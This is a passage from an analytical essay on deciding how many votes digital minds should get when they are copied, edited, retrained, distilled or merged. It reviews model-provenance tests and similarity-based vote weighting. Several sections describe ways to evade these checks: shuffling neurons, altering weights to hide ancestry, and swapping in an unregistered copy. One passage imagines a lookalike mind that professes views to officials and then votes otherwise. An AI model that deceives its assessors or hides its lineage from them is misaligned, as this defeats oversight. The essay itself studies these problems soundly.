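Defining a lineage by traceable descent means that trivial edits gain no extra votes. The 1.7 billion like-minded copies that could pass a test of differences all come from one original, so they would share one vote, and officials would not have to decide whether a difference in favourite colour matters. But a maker with an edited copy can still lie about where it came from, and companies already have commercial reasons to tell the same lie. Ha, Ding and colleagues warn in *Identifying Provenance of Generative Text-to-Image Models* that passing off a fine-tuned image generator as one trained from scratch misleads users and discourages competition.

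A maker can gain another vote by retraining a mind from scratch, without lying about its descent. The new mind inherits no weights, so under this definition it starts a new lineage and gets its own vote, even if it agrees with an existing voter about everything.

A merged mind has several parents and may belong to several lineages. It seems safer to let it share its parents' votes while the parents' lineages stay separate. If merging minds also merged their lineages, anyone who got hold of two opponents' weights could merge copies of them and leave the opponents with one vote instead of two.

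### Testing for shared starting weights

The definition is only useful if officials can recognise a copy whose maker denies copying. When officials can examine the weights, they can use several good tests that Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) developed in *Independence Tests for Language Models*.

Their null hypothesis, the assumption that the tests try to reject, is that the two models' weights are statistically independent. This holds if the models started from independent random weights. The researchers treat only the starting weights as random and everything else about training, including the data, as fixed. Two models trained on the same data from different random weights therefore count as independent. A model distilled from another's answers also counts as independent of it if it had its own random start.

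Their simplest test is a permutation test. To compare a registered mind with an applicant, officials would measure how similar the two sets of weights are, position by position. They would then shuffle the neurons within each of the registered mind's layers, which rearranges its weights without changing its behaviour, and measure again.

After 99 random shuffles, the officials have 100 similarity scores, one for the original order and 99 for the shuffles. If the applicant is unrelated, the original order has no connection with it, so the original order's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. If the applicant is a descendant, its neurons are still in its ancestor's order, and the original order's score should rank first. The p-value, the probability of a match this close between unrelated minds, is then 1 in 100.

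This calculation depends on two assumptions about the registered mind. First, its random starting weights must have been just as likely with the neurons in any other order. Second, its training must have treated all neurons alike, so that shuffling them before training would give the same result as shuffling them afterwards. Standard training methods meet both conditions, but a method that made some neurons learn faster because of their position in the layer would not. The test needs no assumptions about how the applicant was trained, so officials could rely on a match without believing anything the applicant's maker told them.

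A p-value of 1 in 100 is weak evidence in a registry with thousands of minds, and each extra shuffle takes more computing. Zhu and colleagues therefore use a test that needs no shuffling. In each layer, they pair the neurons of one model with those of the other so that the pairs are as similar as possible overall, then use a rank correlation to measure how closely the pairing follows the neurons' original order. For unrelated models the pairing is effectively a random order, and the distribution of such correlations is known, so they can calculate an exact p-value. Combining the p-values from all the layers makes the test much more sensitive.

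They tried the tests on 21 public models with the same architecture as Meta's Llama 7B. Six had been trained from scratch, and the rest were fine-tuned versions. The 21 models form 210 pairs, and the tests identified all 69 related ones. One model, Llemma, had been trained on another 750 billion word-pieces, more than a third of the amount used to train its ancestor, Llama 2. The p-value for Llemma and Llama 2 was still too small for the computer to store.

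With evidence this strong, officials could set a very strict threshold. If they required a p-value below one in a trillion, an honest newcomer compared with a million registered minds would have at most a one-in-a-million chance of a false match.

### Catching a reordered copy

A cheat can defeat these tests by shuffling the copy's neurons before registering it. Zhu and colleagues designed another test to prevent this by matching the activity of neurons inside the two models.

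In the layers the researchers examine, each neuron calculates two numbers from its input, called the gate and the up-projection, and the model multiplies them together. The researchers give both models the same text and record these numbers. They match the neurons of one model to those of the other twice, first by gate activity and then by up-projection activity. In related models, most neurons have a real counterpart, and both matchings tend to find it. In unrelated models, the matchings agree only by chance. A cheat who shuffles the neurons must move both parts of each neuron together to keep the model's behaviour the same, so the two matchings still agree.

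This test has no mathematical guarantee, because nobody can list every change a cheat might make to a model without altering its behaviour. In practice, though, its scores on the 141 unrelated pairs were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as true p-values would be, and its score on every related pair was practically zero.

The researchers also tried to defeat the test. In Vicuna, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, they replaced one of the 32 layers of this kind with a randomly initialised layer twice as wide and trained it to imitate the original. They did this for each layer in turn, and the test still connected Vicuna with Llama 2 every time. The test can also trace parts of a model. It identified the layers of Llama 3.1-8B that Meta had probably used to build the smaller Llama 3.2-3B.

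None of this helps against retraining from scratch. Zhu and colleagues trained two models on the same data with different starting weights and a different data order, then compared them at four stages of training. The p-values and similar scores ranged from 0.027 to 0.93, much as they would for unrelated models. The tests were right by their own definition, but a registry that used them would give each model its own vote.

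Thakur and Khoury (2026) found the same gap with a different method in *Training Leaves Traces*. For each block of a network, they multiply the matrix of outgoing weights, W_out, by the matrix of incoming weights, W_in. If a cheat reorders the neurons with a permutation matrix P, these become W_outPᵀ and PW_in, but their product stays the same because PᵀP is the identity matrix. They then remove a component that all trained networks of this type tend to share and compare what remains. A score near 1 indicates shared ancestry, and a score near 0 indicates none.

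They tested this on small language models trained on simple stories.

| How the second model was made | Average score |
|---|---|
| Storing the weights less precisely | 0.999 |
| Adding a small fine-tuned component | 0.998 |
| Further training | 0.980 |
| Deleting 30 to 70 per cent of the weights | 0.937 |
| Distillation into a new model | 0.002 |
| Independent training | 0.003 |

The distilled models agreed with their teachers more often than before, yet looked no more related to them than unrelated models did. Among larger public models, Code Llama scored only 0.336 against its ancestor Llama 2 after extensive further training, but all seven unrelated models scored below 0.001.

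Someone determined to cheat can also weaken the evidence. In experiments on small networks that did not process language, Thakur and Khoury found that changes designed to hide ancestry could bring the score down to their detection threshold with a 1.5 per cent loss of performance. Getting reliably below the threshold meant a 12 per cent loss. That might ruin a stolen model's commercial value, but it would not stop a false founder from voting.

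### When officials can only ask questions

The owner of a digital mind may refuse to hand over its weights. Officials would then need a black-box test, which uses only the mind's answers or the probabilities it gives to possible next words.

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test of whether a model's answers are closer to a suspected parent's than chance would explain. In trials on more than 600 models, the test found 80 to 90 per cent of the existing relationships, and 90 to 95 per cent of those it reported were real. In *Witness Overlap* (2026), the same test did even better on 176 models, finding 146 of 160 related pairs and wrongly connecting one of 2,400 unrelated pairs.

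Those results would still cause trouble in a large registry. The false-match rate of one in 2,400 is only a rough estimate, but if it were correct and the comparisons were independent, an honest newcomer would have a 4 per cent chance of a false match among 100 registered minds and 98 per cent among 10,000. If 14 of every 160 edited copies escaped detection, a cheat could create 99 false founders in about 1,130 attempts, and edited copies cost almost nothing to make.

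*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to compare all candidate ancestors together and return a set of likely ones. This would suit a registry better than thousands of separate comparisons, and returning a set would also suit merged minds, which have several ancestors.

Another black-box test gives much stronger evidence by using the order of a model's training data. Language models tend to remember text from late in training better than earlier text. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) compare the order of the original model's training data with the probabilities that a suspect model gives to the same passages. If the original's maker shuffled the data randomly, an unrelated model's probabilities would correlate with that order only by chance, so a significant correlation is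 evidence of descent.

The correlations were tiny, usually between 0.001 and 0.1, but with enough passages even a tiny correlation is convincing. The researchers tested more than 40 fine-tuned models and got p-values of about one in 100 million or less for all but six. The three weakest results came from models whose further training had badly damaged their ability to predict ordinary text. Someone trying to disguise a mind's lineage might accept that damage if the mind could still vote.

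The test may need millions of word-pieces from the suspect model, and it needs a record of the order in which the original saw its training data. If a lineage registers a false founder, the same owner controls the original and has a strong motive to falsify that record. The test also wouldn't work on an emulation, which has no training order.

Officials couldn't avoid these demands by measuring only how similarly two minds behave. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that independent models trained on similar data can be more alike than a model and its descendant. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, Code Llama's predictions differed more from those of its ancestor, Llama 2, than two unrelated models' predictions differed from each other.

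Black-box tests have further limits when the subject has a reason to hide its descent. *Stemma* (2026) presents a test of derivation that assumes nobody has adapted the suspect model to recognise the test questions and change its answers. A digital mind capable of voting could probably recognise an eligibility test without such adaptation. Good results during development can also fail to carry over to new models. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) reports a test that needs few resources and separated models perfectly in development. On new models, it could assess only half of the pairs, and it recognised only half of the related pairs among those.

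Most of these tests can't tell a parent from a child or a sibling. This matters less for voting than for copyright, because all three share one vote. It would matter under vote conservation, where officials need to know which mind gave part of its vote to the other. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) proposes a way to tell which model descends from which, even when the weights are secret. A child should inherit its parent's improvement at predicting the text the parent was fine-tuned on, while the parent has no such advantage on text used only to fine-tune the child.

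### Counting teachers as parents

A society could close part of the retraining loophole by also counting a mind as the parent of any mind trained on its answers. A maker who distilled 99 new minds from an existing voter would then gain no votes, even if each started from its own random weights.

Officials would need to identify the teacher, which is sometimes possible from ordinary text. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, build a grammatical profile of each possible teacher by replacing words with their parts of speech and counting sequences of three to five, such as adjective-noun-verb. They discard patterns that all the candidates use about equally, compare the suspect model's answers with each profile, and adjust for candidates that resemble every model.

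They tried this on 12 public models descended from versions of Alibaba's Qwen that DeepSeek had trained on answers from its R1 model. Other developers had trained the models further, in ten cases without any more answers from R1. The method identified R1 as the teacher of all 12 on each of four sets of questions. It also correctly ruled out R1 as the teacher of the two Qwen models that DeepSeek had started from. Unlike some earlier tests for distillation, it needed no logs from the owner.

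The method can only choose among the teachers it has samples from, and closely related teachers may be too similar to separate. Failing to find a teacher doesn't prove there wasn't one. Tests designed for other kinds of descent can do much worse. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) reports a lineage score for three distilled models and four unrelated ones. The score's accuracy was equivalent to ranking the distilled model higher in 2 of the 12 possible comparisons, while guessing would get about six right.

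Even if officials could detect every parent of a model, they would find far too many. The DeepSeek models inherited their weights from an Alibaba model and their reasoning style from R1, so they already connect two companies. Jang and colleagues also mention OLMo 2, whose developers fine-tuned it on answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Models also learn from one another's text on the internet without anyone intending it.

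Suppose there are 100 minds, each pair has a 3 per cent chance that one trained on the other's text, and any such link joins their lineages. Each mind then has about three links on average. According to a standard result on random networks by Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi, the share S of minds in the largest connected group is roughly the solution of

S = 1 − e^(−3S),

which is about 0.94. Some 94 minds would share one vote. The other six would have about five votes between them and could outvote everyone else because they had read so little.

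Letting minds have several parents without joining the parents' lineages would avoid this, but then a founder would have to be a mind that had learned from no other digital mind. Once AI-written text was common in training data, hardly any new minds could qualify, and the minds that existed before then would keep nearly all the votes. A lineage could even publish large amounts of text in the hope that its rivals' next models would train on it and lose their claim to a new vote.

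Officials could ignore teachers who supplied less than a set share of the training data, but even a small share can have a large influence. In the experiments on workplace advice, 50 examples were enough to move a model's politics. Raising the limit would let cheats use more of a teacher's text, while lowering it would catch more honest minds trained on the same websites. And if a maker repeated the original training on human-written data, officials would find no teacher under even the widest rule about outputs. To catch that, they would have to treat shared training data as parentage too, but most language models were trained on much of the same internet text.

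The argument for restricting retrained minds is that a maker can quickly produce reliable supporters. This applies when someone deliberately distils 99 voters, but hardly when one mind has read another's essay.

### Records, weights and inspections

A descent registry needs reliable records, and voluntary ones are poor. Developers on Hugging Face may name a model's parent or leave the field blank, and nobody checks what they write. Bin Adil and Aamir's modelDNA, introduced in the section on merging, is partly a response to this problem. Even careful developers make mistakes. Kuditipudi and colleagues found strong evidence that a Pythia model popular with researchers had been trained on a different version of its data from the one listed in its documentation.

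Officials could instead require makers to register a mind before training it. The registry might issue the random starting weights itself, then check that the finished mind descended from them. Bin Adil and Aamir cite research suggesting that traces of the starting seed persist through training. The check would make it harder to present an edited copy as a founder, but a near-duplicate retrained from weights the registry issued would still pass.

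Officials could also require makers to deposit a record of the training data and its order, which would prevent them from inventing one later. Makers may resist because the data could reveal trade secrets or expose them to copyright claims. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing only part of the order, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles. A mind created before registration began might have no records, and it would be harsh to deny it a vote because its maker had thrown them away.

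Access to weights creates a more serious risk, since anyone with a digital mind's weights and suitable hardware can run a copy of it. Bostrom and Shulman point out that pirating such software can amount to kidnapping. A registry could reduce the risk by storing fingerprints instead of whole minds. Nobody could run a mind from a modelDNA fingerprint, which is about 1.5 megabytes, compared with roughly 15 gigabytes for a typical model of the kind modelDNA examines. Officials would still need access to the full weights whenever someone challenged a result.

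Recent disputes suggest that such challenges would be common. In July 2025, an anonymous group claimed that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group compared how much certain weights varied from layer to layer and found a correlation of 0.927 between the models. People argued for days about what this meant until someone compared it with the figure for unrelated models, roughly 0.3 to 0.7. Huawei denied the claim, the analysis disappeared from its website, and no neutral party could repeat it.

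Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation worse than a missed match. Their tool reports descent only when it estimates a probability of at least 90 per cent, and classes results between 50 and 90 per cent as suggestive but inconclusive. In a test with 13 real parent-child pairs and 107 unrelated ones, it made no false accusations. A voting registry can't leave a result inconclusive forever, because it has to decide whether to issue a ballot. If it gives doubtful applicants their own votes, cheats will edit their copies until the result is doubtful, but if it refuses, honest minds will lose votes without proof of descent.

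Checking the weights that an applicant submits also doesn't prove that those weights will cast the vote. A maker could register an honestly trained mind and then run an edited copy of an existing voter in its place. To prevent this, officials would have to inspect the computers that run registered minds, perhaps without warning.

Bostrom and Shulman already expect society to need some power to monitor private computers, mainly to prevent abuse of the digital minds inside them. They suggest using a digital mind as the inspector. It would have full access to the hardware, report whether it had found a crime, and then discard its memories of everything else. If its source code were public, everyone could check how it worked. A similar inspector could check a voter's weights against the registry and report only whether they matched, without revealing the voter's political opinions.

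This solution is appealing, but the public would also need to know that a particular computer was running the inspector whose code they had read. Bostrom and Shulman add that cryptography might make some things easier to hide. A government that can search every voter's mind also has great power over elections, even if it promises not to keep what it finds.

### Descendants that have become someone else

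Under the descent definition, a descendant never gets its own vote, however much it changes. If the copy in the personnel department came to oppose its original on every issue, the two would still share a vote. The tests used to catch cheats would also make it hard for such a mind to leave its lineage, since Llemma was still recognisable after 750 billion word-pieces of further training.

Defining a lineage by traceable descent would also group minds that have had no contact with each other. Different organisations made Vicuna, Llemma and Orca 2 from Llama 2. If these were digital minds with a claim to vote, they would share one vote because their makers had all saved money by starting from the same public model. A richer maker could train a similar mind from scratch and get it a vote of its own.

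The definition would give our whole species one vote if applied strictly to humans, since we all share ancestors. RogerDearnaley's proposal for uploads avoids this by counting from each human birth, but a fine-tuned AI has no such starting point.

Suppose two digital minds think, act and feel exactly alike, but one is a heavily retrained copy of a registered voter and the other began from random weights. The copy gets part of a vote, while the newcomer gets a whole one. Under Bostrom and Shulman's principle of ontogeny non-discrimination, their different origins don't affect their moral status, so it is hard to see why their origins should affect their votes.

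Bostrom and Shulman's exception for copies made by illegal mass-replication covers a lineage that secretly registers 99 edited copies. It doesn't obviously cover a single, legally made copy that develops its own opinions over many years. Under the descent definition, that copy still gets no vote of its own.

Bostrom and Shulman make the broader point that digital minds are easier to copy than biological ones and may need different rules about reproduction. They also acknowledge that society may have to limit the principle to reach an arrangement most people can accept. These points could justify a rule against copying even when some copies are harmless, much as speed limits apply to careful drivers.

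A rule that makes honest copies give up their claim to a whole vote should at least prevent most of the harm it is meant to prevent. Defining a lineage by descent stops makers who can only afford to edit a copy, but those who can afford to retrain one from scratch still get their extra votes.

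## Sharing votes according to similarity

A similarity definition could close the loophole for retrained minds, because it ignores ancestry and asks how much two minds resemble each other now.

Officials can use such a definition by letting minds share votes to the extent that they are alike, without deciding whether any two are "the same". Two exact copies would have half a vote each, two strangers a whole vote each, and two somewhat similar minds something in between.

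A rule that covered only exact copies would be easy to evade, since a copy with even a tiny edit would be exempt. Elections have a similar problem with nearly identical candidates. Some voting rules give the same result however many identical candidates stand, but *Independence of Approximate Clones* (2026) reports that with four or more candidates, none of the rules it examined keeps this property in general when the candidates differ slightly.

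Clone-robust weighting is meant to work for near-copies too. Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, developed it for benchmarks, the collections of tests that researchers use to compare AI models. If ten tests are nearly identical, the results favour models that are good at them. Berriaud and colleagues then adapted the method to news feeds, where a campaign can post thousands of versions of one message. Neither paper applies it to voters. Berriaud and Wattenhofer point out that elections normally treat voters equally, while there is no obligation to treat tests that way.

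### Five conditions on the weights

Suppose officials can measure the distance between any two minds. A weighting formula uses these distances to give each voter a share of the total vote. Restated for voters, the conditions are roughly these:

- Every voter has a share greater than zero.
- Voters in interchangeable positions have equal shares, so if all voters are equally far apart, they all get the same.
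- Two voters who are nearly alike have nearly equal shares.
- Small changes in the voters produce only small changes in their shares.
- If someone adds near-copies of a voter, the shares of minds at least a fixed distance α from that voter hardly change.

Berriaud and Wattenhofer show that treating near-equals alike conflicts with a stricter condition, under which adding near-copies of a voter never changes the total share of that voter and its copies.

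In their example, A is far from B, C and D, which are all nearly alike. Under the stricter condition, B, C and D together must have half the vote, as a single mind in their place would. If C and D are much closer to each other than to B, they count as one mind, which shares that half equally with B. B then has a quarter of the vote, and C and D have an eighth each. This holds however close together the three are, so B can have twice C's share while being almost identical to C. If B, C and D are instead equally far apart, each has a sixth, so a tiny change in C and D could reduce B's vote by a third.

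Berriaud and Wattenhofer keep the condition about near-equals and drop the stricter one. Near-copies can then add to their group's total, and voters similar to them may lose some of their own shares.

### Averaging over thresholds

Berriaud and colleagues give a method that meets all five conditions for any distance measure. For voters, its simplest version would work as follows.

1. Choose a threshold r and link every pair of minds whose distance is at most r.
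2. Put two minds in the same class if they are linked to each other and to exactly the same other minds.
3. Give every class an equal share of the vote and divide it equally among the members.
4. Do this for every threshold from zero to α and average the results.

Suppose A and B are 2 units apart, C is more than 10 from both, and α is 10. At thresholds below 2, nobody is linked and each mind has a third. From 2 to 10, A and B form one class and have a quarter each, while C has half. If every threshold counts equally, A's share is

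0.2 × 1/3 + 0.8 × 1/4 ≈ 0.27.

A and B have equal shares that add up to about 53 per cent of the vote, and C has about 47 per cent. A and B would have 50 per cent between them if they were identical and 67 per cent if they were unrelated. Their total rises gradually as they become less similar, so an edited copy doesn't suddenly gain a whole vote by passing some threshold of difference.

### How much a lineage can gain by adding copies

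Suppose someone adds near-copies of one voter to an electorate of n, all within distance ρ of the original. For the method above, Berriaud and colleagues prove that the original and its copies together hold at most

(the total share that voters within α of the original held before) + 2n²ρ/α.

The number of copies doesn't appear in this limit, so a million copies face the same limit as a thousand.

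The limit is often too loose to be useful, however. With 100 voters and ρ at 5 per cent of α, the second term is 1,000, although no share can exceed 1. A direct calculation does better if the 99 other voters are all more than α from the copies and from one another. Any two copies are within 2ρ of each other, so at thresholds above 2ρ they form one class with a hundredth of the vote. At lower thresholds, which make up a tenth of the range, they may count separately and could take almost everything. The lineage therefore ends up with at most

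0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109,

or 11 per cent. That is eleven times what it had before, but far from a majority.

Berriaud and colleagues also tried the method on an artificial feed of posts represented as points on a plane. They started with 26 posts and added a campaign of 20 variants of one of them, with ρ at 5 per cent of α. Counting the original, the campaign had 21 of the 46 posts, and so close to half the influence under equal weights. The new weights reduced its influence to about that of a few independent posts. In random feeds of 30 posts, the campaign's share stopped rising as more variants were added, at a level roughly proportional to ρ/α.

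The original 26 posts included six similar ones from independent users, and the formula reduced their influence too. Berriaud and colleagues accept this as unavoidable. A formula that uses only distances can't distinguish honest agreement from a campaign if both produce the same distances.

They also accept that attackers can make their variants different enough that they no longer count as near-copies. This may not matter much in a feed, because a post that barely resembles the original message probably does little to reinforce it. It matters more in an election, because a copy that shares only its maker's politics still casts a useful vote.

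Copies also don't have to be very different from each other to count as separate classes. At a given threshold, two near-identical copies share a class only while they have the same links. If their maker adds a third copy close enough to link to one but not the other, each of the three is in its own class.

A long chain of copies can exploit this at every threshold. In the earlier example, minds have 100 yes-or-no traits, three of which decide how they vote. If α is 20 traits, a lineage can register a copy with one irrelevant trait reversed, another with two reversed, and so on up to 97. With the original, that makes 98 minds, each one trait away from the next. No two of them have exactly the same links at any threshold up to 20, so each counts as a full voter. Against 99 unrelated voters, they hold 98 of 197 shares, just under half. A rule that voters must differ by at least 20 traits would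 have admitted only five of them.

An earlier formula by Berriaud and Wattenhofer handles chains better. It treats every point within a distance r of any voter as an imaginary elector, who divides one vote equally among all the voters within r of that point. Voters who are close together therefore share many of the same electors. If the 98 copies lay one unit apart along a straight line on a plane, and r were 10, they would together get about as much voting weight as seven isolated voters. But the formula is designed for ordinary straight-line distance. When distance is the sum of differences on separate traits, as in the example with 100 traits, the formula can give unequal shares to voters in interchangeable positions.

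### What should the distance measure?

Berriaud and Wattenhofer leave the choice of distance to whoever uses their formula. For an election, this choice matters more than the formula does.

If the distance covers all of a mind's traits, a cheat can gain votes through irrelevant changes, as in the favourite-colour trick.

If the distance covers only political views, these changes gain nothing, but honest voters who agree have to share their votes. Suppose officials measure only the views of 100 unrelated minds on a single yes-or-no question. If 99 say yes and one says no, the two classes each get half the vote, and the result is a tie. Bonifacio and Fioravanti found the same absurdity in voting rules that ignore duplicate ballots.

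More detailed measures of political similarity have the same fault in a milder form. If 60 minds independently arrive at one platform and 40 others hold 40 quite different ones, the 60 together get one of 41 shares, or 2.4 per cent of the vote. Persuasion also becomes almost pointless. In an electorate of 100 minds that all disagree, a mind that wins over another raises its side's share only from 1/100 to 1/99.

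Gitcoin, a crowdfunding platform for open-source software and other public goods, has faced both problems with human donors. It used quadratic funding, which adds up the square roots of a project's donations and squares the total. One person's gift of $100 counts as $100, but gifts of $1 from 100 people count as $10,000. The platform topped up donations from a subsidy fund, scaling the top-ups to fit the money available, so a project had much to gain from fake or coordinated donors.

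*Fair Decisions through Plurality* (Miller, Weyl and Kanich, 2025) describes a version that favours projects whose supporters otherwise give to different things. Between late 2023 and the paper's publication, 32 of the platform's 38 funding rounds used it, alone or blended with the old formula, and gave away about $4 million.

In one early design, donors belonged to the same group only if they had given to exactly the same projects. Miller and colleagues report that the platform dropped this design because colluders could each add small donations to a different selection of other projects. In a round with ten projects, more than 500 people could back the same project and each appear to belong to a different group. Copies of a digital mind could similarly look diverse by changing something trivial, such as their favourite colour.

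The design that Gitcoin kept sometimes penalises honest agreement. Miller and colleagues interviewed eight volunteers who managed funding rounds. One said that when several people independently agreed on which projects were delivering, they "start getting penalized", and that this had already happened. All eight still thought the new formula distributed money better than the old one. A mistaken discount probably seems more tolerable when it reduces a project's grant than when it reduces someone's vote.

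Another early version reduced the effect of donations whenever donors' groups were connected. The groups overlapped so much that it often reduced every donation, and projects received very even funding. This worried people at Gitcoin because good projects no longer stood out. An electorate of AI systems might have the same problem, since models from competing companies are already so alike.

Gitcoin's formula resisted simple fraud quite well. In *Our Sybil Resistance Strategy for GG20*, the platform's designers, Joel_m and umarkhaneth, describe a test on data from a round with just over 4,000 donors. For each project, they split the gifts of each of the ten largest donors among up to 100 fake accounts. Even 1,000 fake accounts gained a project at most 0.2 percentage points of funding. But the designers warn that other strategies might work better, and an attacker who gives the accounts varied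 donation histories would be harder to catch.

Joel_m and umarkhaneth also argue that no version of quadratic funding can fully resist fraud if it calculates subsidies from donations alone. If splitting a donation between fake identities never raised the subsidy, the gifts of two real people would have to count the same as if one person had given both. Repeating this step would make all the donors count as one, and a project with one donor gets no subsidy.

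Others have suggested similar discounts for collective decisions. *Decentralized Society* proposes quadratic funding "discounted by correlation scores" as part of a wider system of governance. Miller and colleagues show how to adapt their formula to quadratic voting, in which each extra vote a person casts on an issue takes more credits than the last.

A voting system could also reward agreement between people who usually disagree, as X does with Community Notes, the corrections that users attach to posts. But *Gaming Consensus* (2026) describes how coordinated groups can fake this agreement. In simulations for *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025), the system could be severely degraded when 5 to 20 per cent of raters were hostile. Coordinated raters could also suppress the notes they targeted while leaving others largely unaffected.

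### Hostile lookalikes

A similarity rule also lets voters attack one another. Suppose three minds are very different from one another and each has a third of the vote. One of them makes nine new minds that match an opponent in everything the officials measure but vote against it.

The opponent and the nine lookalikes form one class, which shares a third of the vote. The opponent gets 1/30 and the lookalikes get 9/30. Adding these to its own third, the attacker controls 19/30, or 63 per cent. The third mind keeps its full share, as the condition about distant voters requires, so the opponent bears the whole loss. The first condition guarantees only that the opponent's share stays above zero, and with 999 lookalikes it would be 1/3,000.

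| | Before | After nine lookalikes |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 10/30 | 1/30 |
| Attacker | 10/30 | 10/30 |
| Lookalikes | none | 9/30 |
| Third mind | 10/30 | 10/30 |

The attack also works in larger electorates. A lone mind facing 99 unrelated opponents can make one lookalike of each. Each lookalike takes half of its target's vote, so the attacker holds 1 + 99/2 = 50.5 of the 100 votes. Under one vote per lineage, an attacker whose false founders were all accepted would also need 99 of them to win a majority. The similarity rule makes the attack more awkward, because each false voter must resemble a particular opponent, but it doesn't increase the number of false voters needed.

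Defining a lineage by descent has a related weakness, since someone who steals a mind's weights could edit a copy to oppose the original and then claim a place in its lineage. But that attack requires the weights, while exploiting a similarity rule may only require imitating the target's behaviour, for example by distillation.

Officials could make lookalikes less effective by counting political views when they measure distance, since a mind that votes the other way would then be further from its target. But this would again penalise minds that honestly agree. A lookalike could also evade the measure by professing its target's opinions when officials assess it before the election, then voting against them in the secret ballot.

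### Edits, retraining and mergers under a similarity rule

A similarity rule can counter trivial edits only as well as officials can tell which traits are trivial. It works well against copies that differ only slightly from one another and from their original, because these mostly share a vote. A careful cheat can get around it by varying more traits or by building a chain of copies, each slightly different from the last.

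The rule's main advantage is that it counters retraining from scratch. A mind with new random weights gets no extra share of the vote for being new if it behaves like an existing voter, and officials can apply the rule without training records or logs of who learned from whom. The retrained mind may still get a larger share than a copy would, because retraining doesn't reproduce every opinion.

A merged mind doesn't keep the votes of the minds that formed it, because the formula recalculates everyone's share from the minds that currently exist. Two unrelated minds that merge become one voter and lose about half of their combined share, while two near-duplicates lose very little. Repeatedly splitting and merging therefore accumulates no extra votes. Absorbing an opponent still helps the absorber, because the merger cancels the opponent's vote.

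But merging makes chains easy to build. Two distant allies with compatible weights can blend them in a hundred slightly different proportions and register all the results. Each blend might resemble the next very closely while the two ends of the chain stay far apart. Under the simplest version of the formula, most of the blends could then earn close to a full share, provided they kept their parents' shared politics.

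### What honest voters would give up

Whoever chooses the distance measure can decide elections. The 60 like-minded voters in the earlier example have 2.4 per cent of the vote if officials measure political views, but they might have 60 per cent if officials measure something on which all 100 minds are far apart. Berriaud and colleagues want the measure for a news feed to be transparent and agreed, partly because it may affect media companies' revenue. Voters would have a stronger claim to a transparent, agreed measure, even though publishing it makes cheating easier. But the electorate can't weight votes by similarity when it chooses the measure, because calculating the weights requires a measure.

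Any such rule also rewards being unusual, so a mind with common tastes could increase its share of the vote by acquiring unusual ones or pretending to have them. If the similarity measure includes political views, a mind could also gain by hiding how much it agrees with other minds.

Voters could also no longer count on a fixed vote. A mind's share could fall from a whole vote to a tenth because a stranger had created nine others like it. Officials could close the register months before an election, but that would only make the attackers start earlier. Officials could also protect existing voters by applying the whole discount to newcomers, but that would favour whoever registered first.

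Berriaud and colleagues prove that, at a single threshold, removing one mind can lower another's share under every rule of their kind. In the three-copy example, the third copy separates the first two into different classes. If it leaves, the first two may have to share again.

Officials would have to examine every voter's traits and keep the results up to date, which is more intrusive than checking ancestry from a fingerprint of the weights. Explaining the results would expose still more. Berriaud and colleagues argue that people should be able to find out why a formula reduced a post's influence, and they propose measures of how much weight two posts share. If officials gave voters the same explanation, a mind would learn which others resembled it. If the measure of similarity were political, it would also learn something about their opinions, despite the secret ballot. Without an explanation,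 though, a voter would have no good way to challenge a mistake.

The calculation is also large. With a million voters, officials must compare about 500 billion pairs before they can calculate anyone's share. Berriaud and colleagues call the computation prohibitive for millions of posts. They suggest applying their formula to a short list chosen in advance, but an election can't leave out voters to save computing time.

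A similarity rule is fairer than a descent definition in one respect, because it gives two minds that are exactly alike the same share whatever their origins. This fits Bostrom and Shulman's principle about origins. But the rule does badly on Shulman and Bostrom's test of whether we would accept the same arrangement for humans. No democracy makes identical twins share a vote, even though twins who grew up together and agree about politics would probably score as near-copies on many measures.

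## Combining descent with similarity, as plant variety law does

Under a combined definition, a mind belongs to an existing lineage only if it descends from the lineage's founder and still resembles the founder in the ways that matter. A copy with a new favourite colour would share its founder's vote, but a copy that had become a different person would get its own. Plant breeders have worked with a similar rule since the 1991 revision of the UPOV Convention, the treaty on rights in new plant varieties.

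A plant breeders' right lets the breeder of a new variety stop others from propagating or selling it, but anyone may still use it to breed another. In *Nador Cott Protection SAS v Asda Stores Limited & Anor* (Mellor, 2026), a case about mandarins, the supermarket chain Asda described how a rival could exploit this. Suppose someone breeds a crisp, juicy apple at great expense. A rival could add a mutation that puts a tiny spot at the base of each leaf, making the tree distinct enough to earn its own right, and sell it in competition with the original.

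The leaf spot does the same job as the favourite colour. The 1991 answer was a category called essentially derived varieties. Under Article 14(5) of the Convention, variety B is essentially derived from an initial variety A if it meets three conditions:

1. B comes predominantly from A, or from another variety that itself comes predominantly from A, and retains the essential characteristics that A's genes produce.
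2. B is clearly distinguishable from A.
3. Apart from differences caused by the act of derivation, B matches A in those essential characteristics.

UPOV, the union that administers the treaty, gives guidance on these terms in its *Explanatory Notes on Essentially Derived Varieties under the 1991 Act* (2023), which do not bind its members. "Predominantly" means that B keeps almost all of A's genome. Essential characteristics are fundamental to the variety as a whole, contribute to its main features, performance or value, and matter to someone who grows, sells or uses it.

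### A new individual with an old vote

B's breeder can get a right in B on the same terms as for any other variety, but anyone who wants to sell B then needs permission from both breeders. In practice, B's breeder pays A's breeder a share of the revenue on terms they agree, according to Garagancea's 2025 presentation for the International Seed Federation, *Update on the EDV Concept by the Seed Industry*.

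Under a similar rule for voting, a derived mind would count as a separate individual, with its own name, property and protection from harm, but would share its founder's vote. Officials could then accept that an edited copy is someone new without giving its maker another vote.

Two features of plant law would be dangerous in an election. A's breeder can refuse permission altogether, and a founder with that power could stop its descendants from voting. B's dependence on A ends when A's right expires. If a founder's death likewise freed its descendants, a lineage with 99 edited copies could go from one vote to 99 by shutting down its founder. The lineage would therefore have to keep its single vote after the founder was gone.

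### Escape by many small steps

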